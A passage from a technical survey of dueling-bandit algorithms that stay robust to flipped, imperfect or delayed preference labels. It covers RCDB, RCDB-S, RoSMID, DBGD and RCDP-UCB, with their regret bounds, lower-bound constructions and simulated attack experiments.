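Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity, and θ* = (1.5, 0.5). Answer X, with features (0.8, 0.2), has a reward of 1.3, and answer Y, with features (0.3, 0.9), has a reward of 0.9. The difference is 0.4, so X wins 60% of the time. A new answer with features (0.9, 0.1) would have a reward of 1.4 and beat Y 62% of the time. A learner with a good estimate of θ* can predict this without showing the new answer.

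Regret in a round is twice the best available reward minus the sum of the rewards of the two options shown, so showing X against Y adds 0.4 if X is the best answer available. Preferences cannot form a cycle because all the rewards lie on one scale. The option with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner for its context, and the winner may change from one question to the next.

The common scale also spreads the effect of a false vote. A false result between two losing arms did not harm WIWR, but here a false vote between any two options shifts the estimate of θ*, and therefore the estimated reward of every other option. The adversary is strong, and C counts only the flipped labels that the learner receives.

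### How much one vote reveals

The slope of the link function determines how much can be learned about rewards from a vote. For the logistic function, the slope at a reward difference of z is 1/(2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ). It equals 1/4 when two options are evenly matched and falls roughly exponentially as the difference grows. Feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ* has length at most B, so the difference is at most 2B, and the smallest slope, κ, is the slope at 2B.

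| Reward bound B | Largest reward difference | Stronger option's win rate there | κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 405 |

When B = 3, a learner must distinguish a win rate of 99.75% from 99.59% to distinguish a reward difference of 6 from 5.5. Distinguishing a difference of 0 from 0.5 is much easier, because the win rates are 50% and 62%.

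### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm of Di and colleagues is called Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit, or RCDB. Let φᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options shown in round i. RCDB gives each vote a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and records its evidence in a d × d matrix,

Σₜ = λI + κ Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over past rounds, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, 1/B². The uncertainty of a pair with feature difference φ is

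u = √(φᵀΣₜ⁻¹φ).

It is small if the learner has often compared options that differ in a similar way, and large otherwise. In each round, RCDB does the following:

1. It fits an estimate θₜ by weighted maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed votes most probable. It solves λθ + Σ wᵢ(σ(φᵢᵀθ) − oᵢ)φᵢ = 0, where oᵢ is 1 if the received vote favours the first option and 0 otherwise.
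2. It gives every pair a score, which is the sum of the two estimated rewards plus β times the pair's uncertainty, and shows the pair with the highest score.
3. It receives the vote, which the adversary may have flipped, and gives it the weight w = min{1, α/u}.

The constant β sets how much the learner explores, and α sets how cautiously it treats unfamiliar comparisons. The weight comes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which used it for ordinary bandits with numerical rewards.

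With ten features, B = 1 and C = 100, the settings in the theorem give α = 0.098. If the learner keeps comparing options that differ by 1 in a single feature, the first vote has an uncertainty of 1 and a weight of about 0.1. The weight of a new vote is about 0.35 after 500 such votes and reaches 1 after about 1,800. The weight depends on the current pair and the earlier pairs but not on the vote itself, so an adversary cannot increase a vote's weight by changing the vote. RCDB also never raises the weight of an old vote, so false votes at the start keep their low weights for the rest of the run.

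Di and colleagues motivate the weight with an approximate calculation. It bounds the variance of the predicted win rate by u², so dividing by u makes votes count less where the prediction is less reliable. Their proof does not need this approximation.

### Why the best-scoring pair is a safe choice

The score adds the two answers' rewards but uses the uncertainty of the difference between them, because a vote provides information only about that difference. For two identical answers this uncertainty is zero, so the learner shows them together only if no other pair is uncertain enough to score higher.

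Suppose that the error in the estimated reward difference of every pair is at most β times the pair's uncertainty. Let a and b be the chosen options and a* the best one. The pair (a*, b) scored no higher than (a, b), and neither did (a*, a). Cancelling the reward that both sides share gives two inequalities, where r̂ is an estimated reward:

- r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + βu(a*, b) ≤ βu(a, b)
- r̂(a*) − r̂(b) + βu(a*, a) ≤ βu(a, b)

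The left-hand sides together contain both estimated gaps and the largest possible error in each, so their sum is at least the round's true regret, which cannot exceed 2βu(a, b). A round can have large regret only if the learner was uncertain about the pair, and in that case the learner also gains information from the vote.

### Why C flips move the estimate by at most αC

The argument above needs a limit on the error of θₜ. Define the distance between two estimates as the length of their difference measured with the matrix Σₜ, that is, √((θ − θ′)ᵀΣₜ(θ − θ′)). If θₜ is within distance β of θ*, the estimated reward difference of every pair is within βu of the truth, as the previous step requires. Flipped labels can increase this distance only a little, for the following reasons:

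1. Flipping one label changes oᵢ by 1, so it changes the sum in the fitting equation by wᵢφᵢ, with a plus or minus sign.
2. The link function's slope is at least κ, so adding a vector v to that sum moves the solution by a distance of at most √(vᵀΣₜ⁻¹v). For v = wᵢφᵢ, this is wᵢ times the pair's current uncertainty.
3. The matrix only grows, so the pair's uncertainty now is no larger than it was when the vote arrived. The shift is therefore at most wᵢuᵢ.
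4. The weight is at most α/uᵢ, so wᵢuᵢ is at most α.
5. Shifts add up to no more than the sum of their sizes, so C flips move the estimate by at most αC.

It makes no difference which labels the adversary flips or when, because step 4 applies to every label.

The estimate would have some error even if every vote were honest. Di and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise in honest votes moves it by at most √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ), whichever pairs the learner shows. They set α = √d/(C√κ), so the flips move it by at most αC = √(d/κ), which is smaller than the noise bound by a factor of √(log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)). With ten features, B = 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.8 for the flips and 41 for the noise.

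Without the weights, each flip could move the estimate by the pair's full uncertainty, which at the start of the run is 2 for a pair of opposite options when B = 1. The limit for 100 early flips would then be 200, about five times the noise limit, and it would grow in proportion to C. He and colleagues explain that this problem gave earlier algorithms for ordinary linear bandits regret of order dC√T. For ten features, 100 flips and a million rounds, dC√T is a million, while dC is 1,000.

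### The regret bound and the cost of caution

The regret of each round is at most 2βu, so we can bound the total regret by adding up the uncertainties. The evidence matrix has only d directions, and each vote reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests. A standard result limits the sum of κwu² over the whole run to about 2d log T.

In rounds where the vote has full weight, this limits the sum of u to the order of √(dT/κ), up to logarithms. Multiplying by β, which is about √(d/κ), gives d√T/κ. In rounds with a reduced weight, wu equals α exactly, so u = wu²/α, and the sum of u is at most of the order of d/(ακ). Multiplying by β and substituting α gives dC/κ. With high probability, the total regret is therefore at most of the order of

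(d√T + dC)/κ,

up to logarithms.

The second term is the extra regret caused by the learner's caution. It depends on C only through α, which the user sets in advance, so it remains even if the adversary never flips a label. A learner set to tolerate more flipped labels gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons, so it takes longer to learn from them.

The constants in the proof are large. With them, the √T term is about 7.7 million for ten features, B = 1 and a million rounds. That exceeds the largest possible regret, 4 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of this size. Without constants and logarithms, the term is about 95,000.

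Di and colleagues report that choosing the pair also takes on the order of k²d² operations a round for k options and d features, or about 26,000 for 32 options and five features. For an infinite set of options, they assume that some other procedure can find the best pair.

### No algorithm can do better for every link function

Di and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order (d√T + dC)/κ. They start with a linear link function of slope 1 and prove the lower bound for each term separately.

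In the proof of the √T term, θ* is one of 2ᵈ candidates whose entries are all ±√(d/T)/20. These entries are so small that T duels cannot reliably determine their signs, and the regret is at least d√T/40.

The proof for the corruption term uses d options, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with a reward of 0. The good option wins 75% of its duels. Whenever it appears, the adversary replaces the result with a coin toss, in up to C duels. The learner picks two options per round, so after Cd/4 rounds it has made Cd/2 picks and can have tested at most half of the options C times. If the good option is among the others, every result so far has been a fair coin toss, and the learner has incurred a regret of 1/2 in each round without the good option. Its total regret is therefore of order dC.

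In contrast, Versatile-DB's corruption term does not grow with the number of arms. The two results do not conflict, because Versatile-DB's bound covers only weak adversaries, which need a much larger C to create the same disguise.

To introduce κ, Di and colleagues multiply the rewards by 1/κ and flatten the link function by the same factor. Every win rate stays the same, so the learner behaves as before, but its regret is 1/κ times as large. Their proof scales up the feature vectors, which then exceed the maximum length of 1 that the upper bound assumes. Scaling up θ* instead avoids this problem, and the upper bound depends only logarithmically on the length of θ*.

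The link function in this construction has slope κ everywhere. The logistic function is steep for evenly matched options and flat only for lopsided pairs, so this lower bound leaves room for improvement.

### RCDB-S: counting evidence by the local slope

RCDB's matrix treats every past vote as if it came from the most lopsided duel possible, where the link function is flattest and a vote is least informative. But a good learner soon compares mostly good options with each other, and the slope of the logistic link for such close duels is near its maximum of 1/4. RCDB-S, a version for the logistic link, weights each vote by an estimate of the slope for that duel, so votes from close duels count for more.

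For each pair, RCDB-S calculates an upper limit on the true reward difference by adding a margin of error to the size of the estimated difference. The slope of the logistic function falls as the difference grows, so the slope at this limit is a safe underestimate of the true slope. RCDB-S chooses pairs using a second evidence matrix, with this slope in place of κ. If B = 3 and the limit is 0.5, the slope is 0.235, and the vote counts for about 95 times as much evidence as it does under RCDB.

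Lopsided duels still reveal little, but the learner cannot have many of them without paying for it. The reward difference between two options is never more than the regret of showing them, so a long series of lopsided duels would itself add a lot of regret. The proof gets an inequality with the regret on both sides and solves it, much like the self-bounding argument for Versatile-DB. The bound is of the order of

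dB^1.5 √T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The first term no longer depends on κ, so it grows only polynomially with B, whereas RCDB's grows exponentially. The last term does not depend on T but can be very large, and Di and colleagues leave it out of the bound in their introduction and conclusion. The table shows the size of the terms for ten features, a million rounds and no flipped labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

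| B | RCDB, √T term | RCDB-S, √T term | RCDB-S, term without T | Run length beyond which RCDB-S has the smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 566,000 | 28,000 | 1.3 million | 6 million |
| 3 | 4.1 million | 52,000 | 149 million | 1.4 billion |

For B = 3 and a million rounds, the term that does not depend on T is more than ten times the largest possible regret of 12 million. The improvement matters only in very long runs or when the rewards are close together.

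The corruption term keeps its factor of 1/κ and gains a factor of B. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can wait to flip votes until a duel where the slope is close to κ. If the learner has n votes on one pair, flipping one of them changes the observed win rate by 1/n, which changes the estimated reward difference by about 1/n divided by the slope. That is 4/n for evenly matched options and 405/n at a difference of 6, so a false vote in the lopsided duel shifts the estimate about 100 times as much. It is still unclear whether a better algorithm could remove 1/κ from the corruption term for the logistic link, because the lower bound relies on a linear link.

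### Guessing how many labels are false

Setting α in RCDB requires knowing C, the number of flipped labels, which a platform seldom knows. Di and colleagues, following He and colleagues, let the user choose a tolerance threshold C̄ and use it in place of C. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If C is larger, the regret is guaranteed only to grow no faster than T, which is true of any algorithm.

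A threshold of √T only doubles the bound for honest votes. In a run of a million labels, it allows for 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. The tolerated share shrinks as the run gets longer, from 1% of 10,000 labels to 0.01% of 100 million. If a constant share of a platform's voters is malicious, the number of flips will therefore eventually exceed the threshold.

The user can choose a higher threshold, but this makes the bound worse. For ten features, B = 1 and a million labels, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

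| Threshold C̄ | Share of labels | Regret bound if C ≤ C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 105,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 190,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.05 million |
| 50,000 | 5% | above the maximum of 4 million |

The possible shift in the estimate grows steadily with the number of flipped labels, C, and the limit on ordinary noise is usually several times larger than the allowance for flips, so the regret need not jump as soon as C exceeds C̄. But the guarantee must fail somewhere beyond that threshold, and He et al. prove that no other algorithm could avoid this.

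### Why good performance on honest votes makes an algorithm vulnerable

He and colleagues proved their theorem for ordinary linear bandits, where the learner picks one option and receives a numerical reward. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most R on every problem with uncorrupted rewards, then on some problem an adversary with a budget of order R/d can make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T.

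The proof compares two cases, each with d options and no random noise. In the honest case, option 1 has a reward of 1/4 and every other option has a reward of 1/8. Each play of another option adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R such plays on average. These plays are spread over d − 1 options, so the learner plays at least one of those options no more than 8R/(d − 1) times on average. With probability at least 1/2, the learner plays that option fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times.

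In the second case, that neglected option is really the best one, with a reward of 3/8. Whenever the learner tries it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8. The learner sees the same feedback as in the honest case, so it settles on option 1 and loses 1/8 in nearly every round.

With ten features, a million rounds and R = d√T = 10,000, the learner tries the neglected option fewer than 17,800 times. The adversary lowers the reward by 1/4 each time, so it needs a total budget of about 4,400. The learner then loses at least 122,000 with probability at least 1/2.

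The lower R is, the less often the learner checks options that look bad, and the fewer flips the adversary needs. Di and colleagues apply this trade-off to duels without proving a separate theorem, but the reasoning carries over. The strong adversary that defeated Versatile-DB also worked this way, disguising X only in the few duels where the algorithm still tried it. To withstand 10,000 flips in a million labels, an algorithm must explore so much that its honest regret on some problems is of order 10,000d, ten times the optimal rate. With C̄ = √T, RCDB tolerates as many flips as any algorithm with near-optimal honest regret can, up to constants and logarithms.

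### A conversion that works only against weak adversaries

Against a weak adversary, an algorithm can do almost as well without knowing C as it could knowing it. WIWR and Versatile-DB show this for a fixed set of arms. For linear bandits and other problems, Wei, Dann and Zimmert's *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed COBE, a general method for converting an algorithm that needs C into one that does not.

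COBE runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess at the amount of corruption C, and picks one at random to act in each round. The lowest guess is about √T. If a test shows that this guess is too low, COBE drops that copy and starts again from a guess twice as large. The final regret bound is worse than the best copy's by only a logarithmic factor. He et al. note that applying COBE to their own algorithm gives regret of order d√T + dC without knowledge of C, if C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any option.

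The method relies on the random draw. Copies with high guesses act rarely, and a weak adversary cannot tell when, so a copy that acts in 1% of rounds receives only about 1% of the corruption. A strong adversary acts after the draw, so it can save its budget for the rounds in which copies with high guesses act. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), COBE's bounds assume a weak adversary.

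No improved version of COBE could fix this, because such a version would contradict the theorem of He and colleagues. The theorem does not apply to weak adversaries. In the example above, a weak adversary has to lower the neglected option's reward in all million rounds, so its total corruption is 250,000 instead of 4,400. A bound of order dC allows a loss of that size.

Later work still measures corruption the way the strong-adversary model does. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* limits the number of flips in the labels received and also allows labels to arrive late. For ordinary linear bandits, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* still cites d√T + dC as the optimal regret bound.

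### An inaccurate model uses up the same tolerance

C can include model error as well as fraud. He and colleagues point out that a bandit whose rewards are not quite linear in the features is a special case of a corrupted bandit. If the linear model is wrong by up to ε in each round, the corruption level over T rounds is at most εT.

Errors in the model can look like corrupted votes. Suppose the model predicts that X beats Y 60% of the time, but visitors choose X 58% of the time. The votes then look as if the model were right and an adversary had reversed 2% of them. With C̄ = √T and a million labels, the guarantee covers an average error of only 0.1 percentage points in the win rates, even if every voter is honest. Di and colleagues list the linear reward as a limitation and suggest neural networks for future work, but a more flexible model would need its own proof.

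### Four attacks on simulated votes

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on simulated votes with the logistic link. They used five features and 32 options, one for each way of setting every feature to +1/√5 or −1/√5. They drew θ* at random and scaled it to length 2. They averaged the regret over ten runs of 2,000 rounds each. The features did not depend on the context, so the best option was the same in every round.

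The adversary could flip 45 labels, which is √T rounded up, or 2.25% of the total. It used one of four attacks:

| Attack | Which labels the adversary flips, up to C |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Every label from the first round on |
| Random | Each label with a fixed probability |
| Adversarial | Only labels that favour the option with the higher true reward |
| Misleading | Whatever makes one chosen suboptimal option win |

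The comparison included three algorithms without protection against false labels. MaxInP keeps a set of options that could still be the best and shows the pair in it whose difference is most uncertain. CoLSTIM shows the option with the highest estimated reward against its toughest competitor, with a bonus for uncertainty. MaxPairUCB chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives every vote full weight, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights.

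RCDB had the lowest regret under all four attacks. CoLSTIM came closest under the greedy and random attacks, but the misleading attack hurt it most. The adversarial attack led to much higher regret than the greedy and random ones because nearly all the labels the learner saw at the start were wrong. Di and colleagues tuned the other algorithms separately for each attack, which favoured them, but set RCDB's parameters from C alone. In a second test, they used the greedy attack and varied C from 20 to 200 flips, or 1% to 10% of the labels. Regret rose roughly linearly with C, as the bound predicts, and RCDB's stayed the lowest.

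The greedy attack favors RCDB because it flips the votes with the least weight. With the theorem's settings, the first vote would have a weight of about 0.09. In the theory, the most damaging attack waits until the learner has nearly settled and then flips only the rare votes that would correct it. None of the four attacks does this, although the misleading attack comes close, because it makes one bad option win every duel it is in.

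The tests also gave RCDB the exact number of flips, so they do not show what happens when the user underestimates it. The bound is uninformative for runs this short, because even without constants and logarithms it is about 25,000, more than the largest possible regret of 16,000. The results are therefore evidence about how the weighting performs in practice on a small problem with a fixed set of options. The comparison omitted RCDB-S. It also omitted WIWR and Versatile-DB, which could have run on these 32 options.

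## Raters who improve and labels that arrive late

RCDB's guarantee allows false labels at any time but assumes that every label arrives before the next round. Raters may instead make large mistakes at first and smaller ones as they gain practice. Some labels also arrive late, for example when a diner reviews a meal days after ordering it.

### Errors that shrink with practice

Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2025) cite behavioural studies in which people refine their preferences as they use a system. They therefore cap the utility shift that a misjudgement causes in round t at a constant times t^(ρ−1), where the imperfection rate ρ lies between 0 and 1. The cap stays constant when ρ = 1 and falls like 1/t when ρ = 0.

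The learner chooses points in a d-dimensional space, which suits a catalogue too large to list. It doesn't know the utility function, but it knows that the function is strongly concave, meaning it has a single peak and falls away from it at least quadratically. Regret is the sum of the two options' gaps, so it cannot exceed 1 per round.

Cheng and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of order at least d·max(√T, T^ρ) on some problem, even if it knows ρ. Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors but has to know ρ. The table gives the rate for a million rounds, with the constant in the cap set to 1.

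| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in round 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Largest error in round 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Largest error in the last round | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Sum of the largest errors over the run | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| T^ρ | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Regret rate with d = 5 | 5,000 | 158,000 |

At ρ = 0.5 the errors don't change the regret rate, because regret is already of order d√T with perfect raters. At ρ = 0.75 the rate is 32 times as high, although the raters end up very accurate. Under the logistic link, an error of 0.032 moves the win rate of an evenly matched pair from 50% to 50.8%.

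### Why fading errors are no easier in the worst case

The cap limits the errors but doesn't force them to shrink. For ρ = 0.75, the cap never drops below 0.032, even in the last round, so an adversary can use an error of 0.032 in every round.

Suppose X's utility is 0.032 higher than Y's. Under the linear link, X wins 51.6% of the time, and a constant shift of −0.032 makes every duel a fair coin toss. The opposite shift would hide an equal lead for Y. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so, as in the lower bound for flipped results, it must lose in at least one of them. Its regret averages 0.016 per round over the two cases, or about 15,800 in a million rounds. In general, a constant error of T^(ρ−1) hides a difference of that size for the whole run, so regret over T rounds is of order T^ρ.

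For ρ = 0.5 the same adversary hides a difference of only 0.001 and causes a regret of about 500. This doesn't raise the regret rate, because telling win rates of 50.05% and 50% apart takes on the order of four million duels. Even perfect raters would not have revealed the better option in time.

Requiring every error to be exactly as large as the cap wouldn't help the learner. Under the linear link, the adversary could choose each error's sign at random, with odds that make the errors average 0.032 in the direction it wants. But the construction needs errors that work against the better option. Honest raters aren't trying to do that, and if their errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel.

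The proof by Cheng and colleagues extends the idea to continuous space. The utility of option a is θ·a − |a|²/2, so the best option is θ, and every coordinate of θ is either +β or −β. The adversary's shift cancels the part of the utility that depends on the sign of a coordinate. A second version covers linear utilities and addresses an open problem that Yao and colleagues posed in 2022.

The factor d in the T^ρ term seems less well supported. The proof uses a different shift to hide each coordinate's sign, but then adds up the regret from all d coordinates as if a single shift had hidden every sign. Hiding all the signs at once can require shifts d times as large, which would exceed the cap. The argument therefore supports a lower bound of order T^ρ but doesn't appear to support d·T^ρ.

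### Climbing uphill on comparisons

RoSMID stands for Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling, and it extends an algorithm that Kumagai published in 2017. It keeps one current option and adjusts it after each vote:

1. It draws a random direction and picks a trial option a short distance away from the current one.
2. It shows both options and receives a vote.
3. If the trial option loses, it forms a gradient estimate that points towards the trial option, with length d divided by the distance between the two. If the trial option wins, the estimate is zero.
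4. It moves the current option a small step against the estimate, away from the option that lost.

Trial options lose more often in directions where the utility falls, so the steps lead uphill on average. (Cheng and colleagues print step 3 in their preprint with winner and loser exchanged, which would lead downhill, but their proof uses the version above.)

The steps follow mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures distance with a second function. RoSMID uses a barrier, which rises to infinity at the edge of the option set and so keeps the learner inside it. It adds curvature to the barrier in every round, which brings the trial option closer to the current one. Late in the run, the distance between them shrinks roughly like 1/√t.

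Dividing by the distance makes the estimate sensitive to raters' errors. Suppose d = 5, the two options are evenly matched and 0.1 apart, and an error of 0.02 changes the win rate by half a percentage point. The algorithm multiplies the vote by 5/0.1 = 50, so the error shifts the average estimate by 0.25 along the line between the options. At a distance of 0.01, the same error shifts it by 2.5. Because the distance shrinks like 1/√t, the effect of a fixed error grows like √t.

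This algorithm handles fading errors well because the large ones come early, when the trial options are far apart. An adversary without a cap could instead save its whole budget for the last rounds. Strong concavity also helps, because it means a learner with low regret must be close to the best option most of the time, and a biased gradient adds regret in proportion to the distance from that option.

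The proof uses this second fact repeatedly. For ρ = 0.75, it starts from a rough regret bound of order T^0.875. That bound limits the distances, which lowers the regret bound to order T^0.8125. The lower bound then limits the distances further, and so on. Each pass halves the gap between the exponent and ρ, so the bound approaches T^0.75.

RoSMID's step size, √(log T)/(d·T^max(0.5, ρ)), depends on the raters' error rate through ρ. With d = 5 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, it is about 0.00074 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.000024 for ρ = 0.75. Smaller steps limit the effect of each biased estimate, but they also slow learning when the raters make no mistakes, so a learner set for ρ = 0.75 can have regret of order T^0.75 even with perfect raters.

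The upper bound has weaknesses too. With the constants in the proof, it exceeds the largest possible regret of one million for both values of ρ. One of those constants contains the barrier's largest curvature over the whole option set, which is infinite because the barrier rises to infinity at the edge. The proof works if the learner stays some fixed distance inside the edge, but the preprint doesn't show that the learner does.

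### The price of tolerance when ρ is unknown

Cheng and colleagues also analyse errors that need not fade, for a learner that doesn't know their total or timing. They compare RoSMID with Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD), which Yue and Joachims proposed in 2009. DBGD requires a concave utility function but no minimum curvature. Like RoSMID, it tries a random direction in each round, but it keeps the distance δ to the trial option fixed and moves towards that option when it wins.

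The distance δ controls a trade-off. A trial option far from the current one adds regret of order δ per round, or δT in total. A trial option close by makes the gradient estimate more sensitive, so a total error of T^ρ adds regret of order T^ρ/δ. With δ of order T^(−x), the bound is of order

√d·(T^(1−x) + T^(x+ρ)).

For a million rounds and x = 0.25, the first term is about 31,600 and each unit of error adds about 32, ignoring constants and d. Widening the trial distance to x = 0.1 reduces the amount each unit adds to about 4 but raises the first term to about 251,000. Cheng and colleagues prove that DBGD can actually incur this larger regret, since on some problem with perfect raters its regret is at least of order T^(1−x).

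RoSMID has the same kind of trade-off when the learning rate is of order T^(−x) for some x from 0.5 up to 1. Its regret is then of order T^x with perfect raters. With imperfect raters, it grows more slowly than T as long as the total error stays below order T^((1+x)/2). The table applies both results to a million rounds, again ignoring constants and d.

| Algorithm and setting | Regret with perfect raters | Total error at which the guarantee fails |
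|---|---|---|
| DBGD, x = 0.25 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| DBGD, x = 0.1 | 251,000 | 251,000 |
| DBGD, x = 0.05 | 501,000 | 501,000 |
| RoSMID, x = 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| RoSMID, x = 0.8 | 63,100 | 251,000 |
| RoSMID, x = 0.9 | 251,000 | 501,000 |

RoSMID achieves the same tolerance with less regret if the utility function is strongly concave. At x = 0.5, it tolerates an average error of 0.032 per vote. RCDB has near-optimal regret when the labels are honest, but it tolerates only about √T false labels, or 1,000 here.

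Much of the difference arises because a strongly concave utility is almost flat near its peak. A learner can try options 0.032 away from the best one in every round and lose only about 0.0005 each time, so an adversary who wants to hide a better direction has to tamper with all of those comparisons. With separate arms, the adversary only has to tamper with the rare duels that include the hidden arm.

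In every row, tolerating more corruption raises the regret under honest feedback. It is still unknown whether errors that can come at any time are harder to handle in this setting than errors that fade. For a total error of T^0.5, RoSMID's bound at x = 0.5 is of order T^0.75 if the errors can come at any time and √T if they fade. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could close this gap, and they name regret of order d√T + d·T^ρ under arbitrary corruption as a goal for future work.

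### Simulated raters

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated votes with d = 5, the logistic link and 100,000 rounds. The options filled a ball of radius 10, and the best one lay at a random point on its surface, where the infinite constant in the proof matters. They averaged five runs for each setting and estimated how fast regret grew by fitting a line to the last 1% of rounds on logarithmic scales.

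When RoSMID was given ρ, the fitted exponent of regret was below ρ for every ρ from 0.5 to 1. This agrees with the upper bound and means that the simulated errors did less damage than the worst case in the lower bound, where regret grows like T^ρ.

In another test the algorithms didn't know ρ, which was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75. RoSMID with x = 0.5 did best. Sparring, the scheme behind Versatile-DB, came close with a gradient-based bandit algorithm choosing each side of the comparison, although it has no guarantee for these utilities. Doubler, another 2014 method by Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, did worst. It compares each new option with one drawn from the choices of an earlier phase, and its guarantee requires a linear link.

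Further runs showed the trade-off. With x = 0.05 for DBGD and x = 0.9 for RoSMID, regret still grew more slowly than T at ρ = 0.95. With x = 0.1 for DBGD and x = 0.8 for RoSMID, both algorithms had lower regret at ρ = 0.5, but their regret grew in proportion to T at ρ = 0.95.

### Labels that have not arrived yet

Raters in these tests answer immediately. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, covers labels that arrive late and a strong adversary that flips up to C of them. It uses RCDB's linear reward model.

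Its model also includes post-serving context, the paper's term for features that become visible only after the learner has made its choice. For example, how much someone enjoys a delivered meal depends on the restaurant's cuisine, which the learner knows beforehand, and on the temperature of the food, which it learns afterwards. The learner therefore trains a predictor of the late features from the early ones and uses the predictions to choose its pair.

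Delays may be random with mean μ, or an adversary may choose them subject to a limit Λ on their sum. In both cases, the harm depends on how many labels are missing at any one time. With random delays, that number is about μ. An adversary who wants to keep n labels back at once must delay the newest by at least two rounds, the one before it by at least three, and so on, so the total delay grows like n²/2. With Λ = 10,000, the adversary can keep back at most 139 labels at once. Let D be μ for random delays and √Λ for adversarial ones.

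### Why the costs add up instead of multiplying

The algorithm, RCDP-UCB, treats a missing label much like a false one. RCDB's weights stop a flipped label from moving the estimate by more than α, and the same clipping limits the harm from a missing label to a small multiple of α. If C labels are false and about D are missing, the estimate is off by at most the order of

√d + αC + αD,

where √d comes from ordinary noise. Setting α = √d/(C + D) keeps the last two terms no larger than the first.

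RCDP-UCB counts every pair it has shown when it calculates uncertainties and weights, because a pair's features are available before its label arrives. It uses only the labels that have arrived to fit the reward estimate. If it also calculated uncertainties from those labels alone, pairs would keep looking unfamiliar until their labels arrived. Each false label could then do more damage the more labels were missing, and the regret bound would contain the product of C and D.

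In each round, RCDP-UCB shows the option with the highest estimated reward. It adds the challenger with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty relative to that option. Its regret is of order

d(√T + C + D),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on κ, if the predictor of the late features learns quickly enough. With ten features, a million rounds, C = 25 and D = 100, the three parts are 10,000, 250 and 1,000. A term of d·C·D would be 25,000.

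The predictor's error must shrink like 1/√t, as it does when the late features depend linearly on the early ones. If the error shrinks only like t^(−a), the bound has an extra term that grows like T^(1−a). When the relationship is merely smooth and there are ten early features, a can be as low as 1/12. For a million rounds, the extra term is then at least of order 316,000 and exceeds everything else in the bound.

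### Which quantities the learner must know

The paper describes RCDP-UCB as agnostic to the delay regime, meaning that it does not require information about whether chance or an adversary causes the delays. It still needs the sum C + D to set α. In the paper's experiments, C + D is 125, so with ten features α is 0.025 and the first vote on an unfamiliar pair gets a weight of 2.5%. If the learner had to guard against only the 25 false labels, the weight would be 12.6%.

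Delays therefore make the learner more cautious even when nobody tampers with the labels. An algorithm that did not use C could not avoid this, because He and colleagues' theorem on strong adversaries applies to runs without delays, which are a special case.

The paper also proves a lower bound for delays. The adversary holds back every label until a certain round, so the learner has to choose without any labels up to that point. With Λ = 10,000, this can last 140 rounds. The paper concludes that its upper bound is optimal for random delays and too high by at most a factor of √d for adversarial ones.

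That conclusion seems too favourable. The lower bound relies on examples in which the rewards grow with the number of features, d. With more than a few features, the reward differences exceed the range in which the proof's link function is valid. If no option is more than one unit better than another, 140 blind rounds add at most 140 to the paper's regret, whatever d is. The upper bound adds d times as much, so it may be too high by a factor of d for both kinds of delay.

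### Tests with false and late labels

The simulations use ten early features, ten options and 2,000 rounds, with results averaged over ten runs. The adversary flips 25 labels (1.25%). In one setting it also uses a delay budget of 10,000 rounds, and in the other the delays are random with a mean of 100 rounds. Both settings give D = 100, but the random delays add up to about 20 times as many rounds.

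RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB, CoLSTIM, MaxInP and MaxPairUCB, both without late features and with late features that every algorithm could learn to predict. When only RCDP-UCB could learn to predict them, it usually had the lowest regret, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the other algorithms had less information.

The paper attributes RCDP-UCB's advantage over RCDB to the weights. But RCDP-UCB also chooses its pairs by a different rule, and no test changes the weights or the rule alone. The ranking stays the same in further tests that vary the number of features, options, false labels and delayed rounds.

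A last set of tests builds preferences from real classification data. In each round the learner chooses among 30 records, and a record's class determines how good it is. RCDP-UCB did best on all three datasets the paper shows, which cover gamma-ray telescope images, satellite images and spam e-mail. A formula generates the labels, so these tests don't show how real raters make mistakes or how long they take.

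### Rewards without a linear formula

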